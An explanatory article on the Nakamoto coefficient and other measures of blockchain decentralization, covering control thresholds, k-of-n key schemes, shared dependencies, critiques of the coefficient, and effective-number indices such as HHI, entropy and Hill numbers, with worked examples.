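# The Nakamoto coefficient and other measures of effective decentralization

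## Entities, thresholds and keys

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of entities that could together take control of a blockchain. It is one of several measures of effective decentralization. Effective decentralization is the number of independent decision-makers a system depends on in practice, not the number of participants on its register. An entity is a person or organisation that makes its own decisions, however many accounts, machines or keys it controls.

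### How a blockchain allots the power to add blocks

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. Its entries are grouped into blocks, and each block contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry must also redo every later block. *Bitcoin*, a 2008 paper published under the pseudonym Nakamoto, proposed such a ledger to solve a problem with digital money. Someone can send a coin that is only data to two payees at once, and the usual remedy was to have a bank or mint check every payment.

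Without a bank, the participants have to decide which block comes next. Nakamoto saw that a vote with one ballot per internet address would fail, because anyone who could obtain many addresses would get as many ballots. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many participants. Blockchains guard against it by tying influence to something scarce.

Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, the scarce resource is computation. Miners keep hashing a candidate block, changing a number in it each time, until the hash falls below a target. There is no shortcut, so a miner with 1% of the network's computing power finds about 1% of the blocks, and each block earns its finder new coins and transaction fees. The software adjusts the target as machines join or leave, so that blocks arrive at a steady pace. When two versions of the ledger conflict, participants follow the one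 that took the most work to produce.

Proof of stake replaces computation with a deposit of coins. Ethereum switched to it in September 2022 and describes the procedure in its guide, *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*. A participant locks up 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, to activate a validator, which proposes and votes on blocks. Every 12 seconds the software picks one validator at random to propose a block, and a committee of others votes on it. A validator that provably cheats, for instance by proposing two rival blocks, can lose some or all of its deposit. One owner can run a thousand validators by depositing 32,000 ether. Influence depends on the total amount deposited, so splitting the same amount among more names adds no votes.

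### Why miners and coin owners join pools

Mining rewards arrive at random, and too rarely for a small miner to plan around. Rosenfeld (2011), in *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems*, calculated that a miner with one dedicated computer, a respectable machine at the time, would find 0.0119 blocks a day on average, or one in about three months, and had a 1.18% chance of earning anything on a given day. Because each attempt is independent, a miner who has found nothing for three months still faces an expected wait of three months. *Majority is not Enough* (2013) estimated that a lone home miner with specialised hardware would probably wait years to find a block.

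A mining pool makes its members' income steadier. An operator coordinates many miners' machines, collects the reward whenever one of them finds a block, and divides it according to the work each has done. A miner's expected income stays the same, less the operator's fee, but its variance is multiplied by the miner's share of the pool's power. A miner who supplies 1% of that power can therefore have a hundredth of the variance of mining alone, which makes the typical swing in income a tenth as large. Bigger pools reduce variance more, which by itself gives miners a reason to join them.

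Some pools pay a fixed sum for every unit of work, whether or not the pool finds a block. The operator bears all the risk of bad luck and charges higher fees in return. *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (2025) still finds this trade of risk for fees in the business. By Rosenfeld's formula, a pool that takes a 5% fee and wants its chance of bankruptcy below 1% needs a reserve of about 46 block rewards. The reserve doesn't depend on the pool's size, so a small pool needs as much as a big one but has less income to build it from.

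Control depends on who fills the blocks, which in most pools is the operator. *SoK*, a survey of research on decentralization (Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias, 2022), notes that pool members only work on the puzzle and often do not check the contents of the block they are working on. Miners can take this power away from the operator by pointing their machines at another pool, but until they do, the operator decides which transactions go in.

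Staking pools are the proof-of-stake counterpart of mining pools. They stake other people's coins and either run validators for them or appoint operators to do so. On Ethereum, they allow people with less than 32 ether to take part. Cosmos and similar systems have a fixed number of validator places, and holders with too little stake to win one must delegate their stake to a validator that has. Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman (2021), in *Decentralisation in the blockchain space*, observe that even if staking removes mining pools, it replaces them with the power of capital, because validating power grows with the deposit.

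### How much power is enough

A control threshold is the share of power, or the number of keys, that someone needs for a particular action, such as rewriting a chain's history, halting the chain or authorising a transaction. In proof of work, the threshold for rewriting recent history at will is half of the mining power. For example, a buyer could pay for goods while secretly mining an alternative chain in which the money went elsewhere. If the secret chain overtakes the public one after the goods arrive, everyone switches to it and the seller loses both the goods and the payment.

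Nakamoto treated the attack as a race between the attacker and honest miners. Let q be the probability that the attacker finds the next block and p the probability that an honest miner does. The probability that an attacker who is z blocks behind ever catches up is (q/p)^z if q is smaller than p, and 1 otherwise. A seller can therefore guard against a minority attacker by waiting. To bring the risk below 0.1%, the seller must wait for 5 blocks if the attacker has 10% of the power, 24 blocks at 30% and 340 blocks at 45%. No wait is long enough against a majority attacker, who can take back their own recent payments and keep other people's transactions out of the ledger. But even a majority attacker cannot create coins from nothing or spend other people's coins, because honest participants reject invalid transactions.

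Many proof-of-stake systems rely on a formal vote instead. On Ethereum, blocks become final once validators with at least two thirds of the stake have voted for them, and after that nobody can reverse them without destroying a great deal of staked ether. Any group with more than a third of the stake can therefore stop blocks from becoming final by not voting. Ethereum's page *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* describes what an attacker gains at each level of stake, and the table below compares those levels with the threshold for mining.

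| Share of power | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Proof of work: more than half of the mining power | Rewrite recent blocks, shut out transactions |
| Ethereum: more than a third of the stake | Stop blocks from becoming final |
| Ethereum: 34% of the stake, plus control over message timing | Make two conflicting versions of the chain final |
| Ethereum: more than half of the stake | Shut out transactions, reorder the most recent blocks |
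| Ethereum: two thirds of the stake | Finalise the blocks of its choice, reverse blocks already final |

An attacker with 34% of the stake can vote for two conflicting versions of the record and arrange for half of the honest 66% to receive each version in time to vote for it. Each version then gets 67% of the vote, 34% from the attacker and 33% from honest validators. The attacker loses its whole deposit. *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* (Motepalli and Jacobsen, 2023), a study of ten proof-of-stake chains, sets the threshold for halting a chain at one third and for corrupting its record at two thirds. The two-thirds figure leaves out attacks that trick honest validators into supporting both versions. A coefficient therefore means little unless its author states what the counted entities could do.

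The thresholds are also approximate. When Ethereum has gone more than four epochs (about 26 minutes) without finalizing a block, the protocol begins to drain the deposits of validators that fail to vote with the majority, until the others again hold two thirds of the stake. After a worse attack, users could agree to abandon the attacker's version of the chain. A threshold can also overstate the power an attacker needs. *Are Blockchains Decentralized?* (Sultanik, Remie and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US defence research agency DARPA, estimated that about 49% of Bitcoin's mining power would have been enough for a majority attack in the first half of 2021, because some computers had an outdated view of the network.

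### Machines, validators, entities and dependencies

Claims about decentralization usually rest on a count, but people count different things. Some count machines on the network, although the great majority of Bitcoin's appear to do no mining. Others count accounts or validators, which are entries in the system's register. Neither count gives the number of entities. Several entities may also have a shared dependency, meaning a host, supplier, program, government or owner through which someone could compromise or stop them all at once. For example, one company might own a thousand validators, run them on a dozen machines and rent all the machines from one cloud provider. Ovezik and colleagues note that the provider could cut the machines off from the network and might have access to their private keys.

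The number of validators is easy to look up because their register is public, but it is a poor guide to control because the list of entities behind them is not public. Motepalli and Jacobsen imagine a chain with 1,000 validators, one of which holds 90% of the weight. Deciding what counts as a single entity also takes judgement. A program maintained by a large organisation may involve more people than one maintained by a handful of independent developers, yet have only one legal person behind it.

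Sultanik and colleagues report that on 25 August 2021 the proof-of-stake chain Ethereum was preparing to adopt had up to 219,182 validators. The four largest depositors held more than a third of the stake, enough to stop blocks from becoming final, and had 12 nodes between them. The paper's table lists Ethereum's coefficient as 12, apparently the number of nodes, though counting owners would make it at most four. The table does count owners for Binance Smart Chain. Seven validators made up a third of the stake there, but the exchange Binance controlled three of them, so the coefficient is listed as five. Ethereum therefore looks more than twice as decentralized as Binance's chain in the table, but counting owners for both puts it slightly behind. Ethereum now has close to a million validators according to Chainstack, a company that sells access to blockchain nodes, but that figure doesn't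 show how many entities run them.

The length of the register is a system's nominal decentralization. Its effective decentralization is the number of independent entities, or dependencies, needed to control the system. Bodó and colleagues warn against confusing the two, because a network with a decentralized design may not be decentralized once people deploy it. Effective decentralization is also different from security. Ovezik and colleagues remark that a centralized system can be safer, depending on the threat, and that the main security benefit of spreading control is resilience to single points of failure.

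### Arrangements with k of n keys

Some systems share control without weighing anyone's computation or coins. In a k-of-n arrangement, n keyholders have one key each, and an action goes ahead only if at least k of them approve it. Some cryptocurrency wallets work this way. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019), a bulletin of the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of an owner who splits a secret number among five friends so that any three can recover it.

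The secret in their example is 6. The owner picks two random numbers, 9 and 8, and forms the curve p(x) = 6 + 9x + 8x², keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The curve's value at x = 0 is the secret. The five friends each receive one of its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three friends can recover the secret. Two friends learn nothing about it, because every possible secret has a curve that passes through both of their points. More elaborate schemes let the parties produce a joint signature without assembling the key in one place.

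A k-of-n scheme requires approval from k of its n keyholders. Its authorising number is the fewest parties that can supply k approvals, and its blocking number is the fewest that can prevent k approvals. If all keyholders are independent, the authorising number is k and the blocking number is n − k + 1, because blocking must leave at most k − 1 keyholders willing to approve. A 3-of-5 scheme takes three parties to authorise and three to block, while a 5-of-7 scheme takes five to authorise and three to block. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, each extra approval required lowers the blocking number by one. Ethereum's vote has the same structure. If 67 of 100 equal validators must agree, 34 can prevent agreement.

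These counts assume that the keys are held independently. If one firm stores three of the five keys in a 3-of-5 arrangement, a thief who breaks into that firm can authorise anything, and an outage there stops everything, so the number of separate failures needed for either outcome falls from three to one. Brandão and colleagues caution that a threshold alone does not make a scheme safer than a single key, since the extra components and the channels between them may give an attacker more targets. They therefore want comparisons of such schemes to consider features including whether the components have different operators, vendors and locations.

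Some researchers propose arrangements of this kind for AI compute, the chips that train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips that would start a workload only after all the designated parties had signed it. The paper presents this as a speculative measure that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify. With n independent parties, the authorising number would be n and the blocking number would be one.

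## The Nakamoto coefficient and how it is computed

In *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017), Srinivasan and Lee proposed the Nakamoto coefficient so that developers could measure how decentralized a system was and whether a change made it more so. They started from the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality in economics, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and approaches 1 when one party has nearly everything. But it doesn't measure how many participants there are. A thousand equal participants have a Gini coefficient of 0, and so does a single participant who owns the whole system.

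Srinivasan and Lee imagined a currency that depends on 1,000 exchanges, with a Gini coefficient of 0.8, and 10 miners, with a Gini coefficient of 0.7. An attacker might need to compromise 57 exchanges but only three miners, so the miners could be the weak point even though their shares are more equal. Srinivasan and Lee therefore decided to count the entities an attacker would need to compromise.

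### The 2017 method

The analyst first lists the system's essential subsystems, meaning those through which someone could compromise the whole system. Within each subsystem, the analyst adds up the entities' shares, largest first, until the total reaches a threshold, which Srinivasan and Lee set at 51%. The number of entities added is that subsystem's Nakamoto coefficient. Adding the largest shares first gives the smallest possible number, since no other group with the same number of members has a larger combined share. The analyst then takes the lowest coefficient among the subsystems as the "minimum Nakamoto coefficient" of the whole system, because an attacker can choose the easiest subsystem to compromise.

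Srinivasan and Lee applied the method to six subsystems of Bitcoin and Ethereum.

| Subsystem | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Mining | Block rewards over 24 hours |
| Client software | Use of each program |
| Developers | Recorded changes to the main program |
| Exchanges | Trading volume over 24 hours |
| Nodes | Number in each country |
| Owners | Balances of addresses holding more than about $500,000 |

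A client is the program that connects a participant's computer to the network. In 2017 about 76% of Ethereum's clients were copies of geth, and most Bitcoin users ran Bitcoin Core. Each program passed the threshold by itself, so client software had a coefficient of 1 on both networks. A coefficient cannot be lower than 1, so the minimum for each network was also 1.

Srinivasan and Lee acknowledged that that answer depended on counting client software as essential, and that other lists of subsystems would give other results. They took no position on whether relying on one client was a weakness. Treating founders as essential would give Ethereum a 1 because of Vitalik Buterin, and counting countries with substantial mining would give Bitcoin a 1 because a Chinese crackdown would have hit more than 51% of its mining. If Ethereum's client software became more varied, they expected its next weak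 point to be its developers or its miners.

A score of 1 can therefore mean that a single company, person, program or government could compromise the system. These risks are very different, and a program or government is a shared dependency rather than an entity with a share of the power.

Some of the six subsystems also have no control threshold. Two developers had made 51% of the recorded changes to geth, which gave it a developer coefficient of 2, but writing most past changes does not give anyone control over the next one. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing* (Ju, Valavi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the coefficient assumes a share at which a coalition controls the whole system. Block production often has such a threshold, but many of the markets and applications built around a blockchain do not. The paper therefore examines each subsystem separately.

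Brown, in *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum*, adapted the list after Ethereum moved to proof of stake. He replaced mining power with the amount staked through each pool and left out exchanges because he saw no strong case that they mattered. He also dropped developers, because Ethereum by then had several clients with separate teams, so counting clients covered them. He added newer services, such as the specialist firms that assemble blocks for validators to propose, but gave these services less weight because validators can go back to building their own blocks if the services misbehave. Brown combined his scores with a weighted geometric mean, so every subsystem affects the result, not only the most concentrated one. The result is useful for following a trend, but it is no longer the number of entities an attacker needs.

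### A formula for any threshold

Srinivasan and Lee allowed for other thresholds, suggesting that an attacker might need 75% of exchanges but only 51% of miners. A general formula covers all such cases. Put the shares in order of size, so that w₁ is the largest, and let W be their total. For a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau), the coefficient is

N(τ) = min{k : w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ > τW}

or, in words, the smallest number of entities whose combined share is more than τ of the total. In the Blockchain Technology Lab's *Metrics*, a guide to measuring software, researchers at the University of Edinburgh call this the tau-decentralization index and set τ to 0.66 unless the user picks another value. Chu and Wang (2018), in *The Curses of Blockchain Decentralization*, had defined much the same count. In the data they cited, four miners had more than 53% of Bitcoin's mining power and 16 had 90%, so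 the answer was four or about 16 depending on the threshold.

The "51%" in the original definition should read "more than half", because any share above half is enough for a majority attack. Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*, call the habitual use of 51% a mistake and replace it with whatever share gives full control of the system in question. Ju and colleagues still write "at least 0.51" in their formula. If the two largest miners have 30% and 20.5%, they have a majority together, but an analyst who tests for 51% will add a third miner and report a coefficient that is too high.

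Chains that finalise blocks by a vote need more than one coefficient. *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (Motepalli and Jacobsen, 2025) defines one for liveness, the ability to keep producing blocks, and one for safety, the assurance that everyone keeps the same record. The liveness coefficient is the smallest number of validators who together hold at least a third of the stake and could halt the chain. The safety coefficient is the smallest number who together hold at least two thirds and could finalise blocks on their own. An attacker with 34% of the stake can also break safety by dividing the honest validators, as on Ethereum, so "halting coefficient" and "finalising coefficient" are more accurate names.

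The difference between "at least" and "more than" matters when there are few validators with equal stakes. Suppose there are nine equal validators, any six of whom can finalise a block. Three of them hold exactly a third of the stake, so Motepalli and Jacobsen's formula gives a halting coefficient of three. But if three stop voting, the other six can still finalise blocks, so it takes four to halt the chain.

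Motepalli and Jacobsen also divide each count by the number of validators and report a percentage, to make chains of different sizes comparable. This can rank chains in the wrong order. If an attacker needs 4 validators out of 10 on one chain and 100 out of 1,000 on another, the percentages are 40% and 10%, so the larger chain looks worse even though the attacker needs 25 times as many validators there. Motepalli and Jacobsen caution that the percentage means little without the number of validators.

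Authors also use the name "Nakamoto coefficient", without a qualifier, for different thresholds. Trail of Bits, the security firm behind the DARPA study by Sultanik and colleagues, defines it as the minimum number of entities needed to disrupt a system. *Sark* (2025), a proposal for a different kind of ledger, uses the name for a threshold of 33.4% and has a separate "takeover threshold" of 66.7%. Two published coefficients for the same chain can therefore differ without either being wrong.

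### A worked example

Suppose seven entities have 40, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of the power. The largest has more than a third, so the halting coefficient is 1. Adding an entity with 15 per cent brings the total to 55 per cent, which is more than half, so the majority coefficient is 2. Adding the other entity with 15 per cent brings the total to 70 per cent, which is more than two thirds, so the finalising coefficient is 3.

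Now suppose that an investigator discovers that two of the entities have the same owner. The effect depends on which two they are.

| Shares (per cent) | Halting: more than 1/3 | Majority: more than 1/2 | Finalising: at least 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The two 15s merged: 40, 30, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The 40 merged with a 15: 55, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

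If the same person owns both 15s, the majority coefficient stays at 2, because no one holds more than half alone, but the owners of the 40 and the merged 30 together hold 70 per cent. If the owner of the 40 also owns a 15, the majority coefficient falls to 1. The halting coefficient is already at its minimum, so it stays the same in both cases.

Merging two entities never raises the Nakamoto coefficient. It lowers the coefficient by at most one, because any group that passes the threshold after the merger would have needed at most one more member to pass it before. An analyst who overlooks one link between two entities therefore overstates the coefficient by at most one. But if the true coefficient is 1 and the analyst reports 2, the error hides that one party can act alone. *From Concept to Measurement* (2025), a survey of blockchain measures, also notes that shared ownership can make the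 coefficient overstate decentralization.

### Counting shared dependencies

The right unit to count depends on the threat. *How Many Keys Must a Quantum Computer Break* (2026) counts validators' private keys, because a quantum computer able to work them out would have to break each one separately. A company with a thousand validators therefore counts as a thousand targets for a quantum attacker, but as only one for someone who bribes or threatens it. A failure at a cloud host can hit many companies at once, so for that threat, companies that share a host are counted together.

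*Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) criticises the coefficient and similar measures for recording each participant's share but not the dependencies between participants. An analyst can include some of these dependencies by counting them instead of entities. The coefficient is then the smallest number of dependencies that could together cause the failure or compromise of entities holding more than τ of the power.

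Suppose that, in the worked example, one host runs the machines of the holders of 15, 15, 10, 10 and 5 per cent. That host alone exposes 55 per cent, so the majority coefficient is 1 when the analyst counts dependencies rather than 2 when counting entities, even though the largest entity is not one of the host's customers.

The host's power over this 55 per cent depends on its access. If it could take over its customers' machines and keys, it would control a majority. If it could only switch the machines off, it could still halt a chain that needs two thirds of the stake to finalise blocks. On a proof-of-work chain, switching them off would leave only two miners, with 40 and 5 per cent of the original power. The larger would then have 40/45 of the remaining power, or 89 per cent.

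Ranking by size no longer guarantees the right answer, because dependencies overlap and each entity must count only once. Suppose that the threshold is 75 per cent and the seven entities have these three dependencies:

- A host serves the 40 and the first 15, exposing 55 per cent.
- A software supplier serves the 40 and a 10, exposing 50 per cent.
- A key-storage firm serves both 15s, exposing 30 per cent.

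The correct count is two, because the supplier and the storage firm together expose 80 per cent. An analyst who starts with the host, because it exposes the most, gets a count of three, since adding the supplier brings the total to only 65 per cent and adding the storage firm instead brings it to only 70.

This is a partial set-cover problem. For a short list, the analyst can check each dependency alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on, stopping at the first group that passes the threshold. Ten dependencies form 1,023 possible groups and 20 form about a million, which a computer can check quickly. Each additional dependency roughly doubles the number of groups, so a long list may need an approximate method.

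Researchers have made similar counts for Stellar and MobileCoin, two payment networks in which each node chooses which other nodes to rely on. No node has a fixed share of a total, so they look for blocking sets, whose members could halt the network, and splitting sets, whose members could make honest nodes disagree. *The Sum of Its Parts* (2020), which examined Stellar, points out that merging nodes by country or internet provider reveals different threats. *Crawling the MobileCoin Quorum System* (2021) merged MobileCoin's nodes in this way and found that Microsoft, as a host, could block or split the network alone. The nodes in the Netherlands could also block it, as could those of one organisation, MobileCoin Worldwide.

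Engineers who run backup systems in the cloud have the same difficulty. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* describes how systems that seem independent may share hidden dependencies, and proposes a way to audit these dependencies before a failure. Wright (2015), in slides about that paper, uses the term "risk group" for a set of components that would cause an outage if they all failed together. The size of the smallest risk group is a blocking number counted over dependencies. Finding it requires a record of who depends on what, which a blockchain's register of validators does not provide.

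### Harding's objections

Harding replied to Srinivasan and Lee in 2017 with *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*. He preferred the name "minimum majority measure" because English already has the word "majority" for more than half of a group. His other objections concern the data, the purpose of measuring, attacks by minorities and the treatment of client software.

Srinivasan and Lee claimed that measures like theirs can be computed unambiguously. Harding answered that the inputs come largely from the parties being measured. Miners choose what name to put in a block, node operators routinely fake their software version, developers can sign their work with any name, and exchanges have published false trading volumes. The node data came from a service run by Srinivasan and Lee's company. The service detected only nodes that accept incoming connections, which by some estimates are less than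 5% of the total.

Harding is right that the result is only as reliable as the names and numbers people choose to report, even if the arithmetic is exact. The errors tend to overstate decentralization, because an entity that wants to look small can split itself among several names. For this reason, Ju and colleagues treat the decentralization they measure from blockchain addresses as an upper limit on the real amount.

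Harding would rather most of this data did not exist. A miner who signs blocks becomes a target, and his ideal was many small, anonymous miners. He also wanted developers to work anonymously, at least until their changes were in use, so nobody would have a reason to compromise them. Srinivasan and Lee had argued that people must be able to measure decentralization before they can improve it. Harding replied that Bitcoin had been reasonably successful at staying decentralized because people tackled known causes of concentration, for example by relaying blocks faster and keeping nodes cheap to run.

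But one of Harding's examples counts against anonymity. He mentions GHash.io, a pool that obtained a majority of Bitcoin's mining power, and says that mining power is measurable only because miners put their names in blocks. Anonymity protects honest miners from attackers, but if all miners were anonymous, one entity with 60% of the power would look the same as many small ones.

Attacks by miners with less than half of the mining power are a more serious problem for the coefficient. Harding noted that these miners can also undo a payment if they are willing to spend resources on the attempt. He considered payments fairly safe after one block if no miner has more than 1% of the power, and quite safe after six blocks if none has more than 10%.

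The majority coefficient doesn't measure the chance that a miner with less than half the hash power will succeed in an attack. In the worked example the coefficient is 2, but by Nakamoto's formula the largest miner, with 40%, would catch up from six blocks behind with a probability of (40/60)⁶, or about 9%. Another chain might have miners with 26% and 25% and 49 miners with 1% each. Its coefficient is also 2, but its largest miner would catch up with a probability of only (26/74)⁶, or about 0.2%. Lowering τ doesn't fix this, because the probability rises gradually with the attacker's share and there is no threshold below half at which attacks become dangerous. A coefficient of 2 therefore doesn't mean that no single miner can do harm, though Srinivasan and Lee did not claim to measure attacks that only sometimes succeed.

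They noted that Bitcoin and Ethereum could raise their scores from 1 if more people used alternative clients, but Harding thought this could make Bitcoin less safe. Two programs meant to follow the same rules may differ because of a bug, and their users could then disagree about which payments are valid. Extra programs also make more work for the developers who review code, and Harding relied on those reviewers to warn others if someone tried to slip in a harmful change.

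When one client program dominates, its faults affect everyone, but using several programs creates the risk that they will disagree with each other. Srinivasan and Lee's calculation counts only the first risk. They took no position on whether a dominant client is a weakness, so Harding's objection does not refute their argument, but it may invalidate Bitcoin's score of 1. If he is right, client software does not belong in the calculation, and Bitcoin's coefficient has to come from another subsystem.

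### The cost of corruption and the entities left out

The coefficient treats every entity as equally hard to corrupt. Suppose that in the worked example the holder of the 40 has excellent security and would cost 10 units to corrupt, while each of the others would cost 1. Corrupting the smallest majority group, the 40 and a 15, would cost 11 units. Corrupting the holders of 15, 15, 10, 10 and 5, who also have a majority, would cost only 5. The cheapest attack therefore involves five entities, although the coefficient is 2. The simple count works better in *How Many Keys Must a Quantum Computer Break*, because each key takes the attacker the same time to break.

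The coefficient also gives almost no information about the entities outside the smallest group, which matters if that group fails and the others have to keep the system running. The worked example and the chain with 49 small miners both have a coefficient of 2. If the 40 and one 15 drop out of the worked example, the remaining shares are 15, 10, 10, 5 and 5, and two entities again have a majority. If the two largest miners drop out of the chain, 25 of the remaining 49 are needed for a majority.

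Ju and colleagues tested this on seven blockchains by removing the smallest majority group from each day's data and comparing the original score with the score of the remaining entities. For the Nakamoto coefficient, the correlation between the two scores ranged from about zero to 0.97, so on some chains the original score did not predict the score after the removal. For entropy, an index that uses every entity's share, the correlation ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. The test somewhat favours entropy, because the original entropy score already includes the remaining entities' shares.

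## Indices that give an effective number of participants

The Nakamoto coefficient depends on a few large shares and a threshold. Several older indices use every share. Most of them convert into an effective number, the number of equal participants that would give the same index value as the actual shares. A chain with an effective number of 4 is as concentrated, by that index, as one with four equal participants.

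### From shares to an effective number

*Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) describes how to convert an index into an effective number of participants, D, by setting the index for D equal participants equal to the index of the actual shares and solving for D.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares. Economists use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. As Zhang, Ma and Liu recount in *SoK: Blockchain Decentralization*, Hirschman and Herfindahl developed it independently, in 1945 and 1950. D equal participants have a share of 1/D each, so their HHI is D × (1/D)² = 1/D. Solving for D gives

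effective number = 1/HHI = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares as fractions of the total. The seven entities of the worked example, with 40, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, have an HHI of 0.16 + 2 × 0.0225 + 2 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.0025 = 0.23. Their effective number is 1/0.23, or about 4.3.

The HHI is also the probability that the same entity made two blocks picked at random from a long record. The chance that the largest entity made both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Adding the squared shares of the other six entities brings the total to 23%.

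Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to predict who made a randomly chosen block. Its formula is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

For D equal participants, the entropy H is ln D, so the effective number is e^H. The seven entities have an entropy of about 1.70 and an effective number of about 5.5. Many authors use base-2 logarithms and give the entropy in bits. The effective number is then 2^H, which has the same value.

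Entropy is easy to misread unless it is converted to an effective number. Jost compares a community of eight equally common species with one of 16. The second is twice as diverse in any ordinary sense, but its entropy is 4 bits rather than 3. The effective number doubles when every participant splits into two equal halves, as a count should. The conversion also makes published results easier to understand. Ju and colleagues found that the marketplaces for non-fungible tokens (unique digital items such as artworks) had an average entropy of 0.29 bits before 2022, which corresponds to 1.2 equal marketplaces.

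An effective number also addresses two complaints about the raw indices. Ju and colleagues prefer entropy to the HHI partly because the HHI becomes tiny when there are many entities, which makes highly decentralized systems hard to compare. In a later survey, *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization*, Ovezik and colleagues object that there is no clear way to interpret an entropy value. A system of 1,000 equal entities has an HHI of 0.001 and an entropy of 6.9 (using natural logarithms), but both convert to 1,000. Zhang, Ma and Liu already use 2 raised to the entropy as their decentralization index, but they apply it to transactions, so it gives an effective number of transactions, not entities.

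### Political parties, species and Hill's family

Laakso and Taagepera brought the idea to political science in *"Effective" Number of Parties* (1979). Researchers disagreed about whether having many parties destabilises a political system, and Laakso and Taagepera argued that they first needed a way to count parties that took account of size. A plain count gives a party with two seats the same weight as one with 200. Their effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote or seat shares, which is 1/HHI. Economists already knew of this conversion. *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* cites Adelman's 1969 comment on the HHI as a "numbers-equivalent".

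A guide from Trinity College Dublin explains that an effective number of parties of 4.14 means a party system is as fragmented as if it had 4.14 parties of equal size. The guide warns against treating this as the actual number of parties. In *How Many Parties?*, Greene and Bevan (2013) argue that the measure hardly responds to small parties, so researchers who rely on it may conclude that party systems are more stable than they are. They propose an alternative based on entropy.

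Ecologists had the same choice between indices, and Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, showed that they did not have to treat the candidates as rivals. The number of species, the entropy and the sum of squared shares all belong to one family, whose members differ only in how much they take rare species into account. The effective number of order q is

D(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

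At q = 0 every share above zero counts as 1, so D(0) is the number of participants. At q = 2 the exponent 1/(1 − q) is −1, so D(2) is 1/HHI. At q = 1 the formula divides by zero, but as q approaches 1 its value approaches the exponential of the entropy. As q grows without limit, D(q) approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

A higher order gives more weight to large shares. In the worked example, the largest entity's share is eight times the smallest's, but its squared share is 64 times as large. The effective number for the seven entities therefore falls from 7 at order 0 to 5.5 at order 1 and 4.3 at order 2, and it approaches 1/0.4, or 2.5, as the order increases further.

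One reason to prefer Hill's numbers is that they are the only measures that meet a list of natural requirements, so long as different species are treated as having nothing in common. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), a paper on measuring diversity in science and machine learning, cites Leinster's proof of this. The requirements include that the measure be an effective number and that the diversity of a whole depend only on the sizes and diversities of its separate parts.

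The proof doesn't determine which order to use, and the choice can change which of two communities ranks as more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity* (2012), therefore recommend plotting the effective number for every order. They compared published counts of seabed animals from 16 places on the Norwegian continental shelf. The curves crossed in at least 53 of the 120 pairs of places, so the ranking within those pairs depended on the order. In practice a few points on the curve are enough. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025), a paper on sorting data into groups, for example, uses orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity.

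### The Gini coefficient and inequality

The Gini coefficient averages the differences between all pairs of shares and compares the result with the average share. It measures inequality rather than the number of holders, so two equal holders and a thousand equal holders both score 0. Unequal groups of different sizes can also have the same score. Two holders with 65 and 35 per cent have a Gini coefficient of 0.15, and so do four holders with 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent. Their effective numbers by HHI are 1.8 and 3.6, and only the first group has a majority holder.

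The Gini coefficient can also fall when control becomes more concentrated. In the worked example it is 0.37. If the two entities with 5 per cent each turn out to have the same owner, there are six entities, with 40, 15, 15, 10, 10 and 10 per cent. The coefficient drops to 0.28 because the smallest holders are now closer to the rest. Merging two holders can never raise an effective number based on HHI or entropy.

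The Gini coefficient also depends on who is on the list. Ovezik and colleagues calculate that holdings of 3, 2 and 1 have a coefficient of 0.22, which rises to 0.42 if the list includes a fourth participant with nothing. An analyst comparing miners must therefore decide whether to include those who tried and failed to find a block. A participant with a share of zero does not change the HHI or the entropy.

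### A majority holder among many small ones

Now suppose one entity has 51 per cent of the power and 49 others have 1 per cent each. The table compares this system with the worked example.

| Measure | Shares of 40, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 | One share of 51 and 49 of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entities (order 0) | 7 | 50 |
| Exponential of entropy (order 1) | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| 1/HHI (order 2) | 4.3 | 3.8 |
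| 1/largest share (order infinity) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority coefficient | 2 | 1 |

The system with a majority holder has an effective number of 13.5 by entropy, which makes it look more than twice as decentralized as the worked example, and 3.8 by HHI, which makes it look slightly less decentralized. Neither number shows that one entity can do whatever a majority can do.

Ovezik and colleagues warn that entropy can rise without limit while one participant holds more than half, if there are enough others. If each of the 49 small holders splits into 100, the effective number by entropy rises from 13.5 to about 129, although the majority holder is as powerful as before. The effective number by HHI stays at about 3.8.

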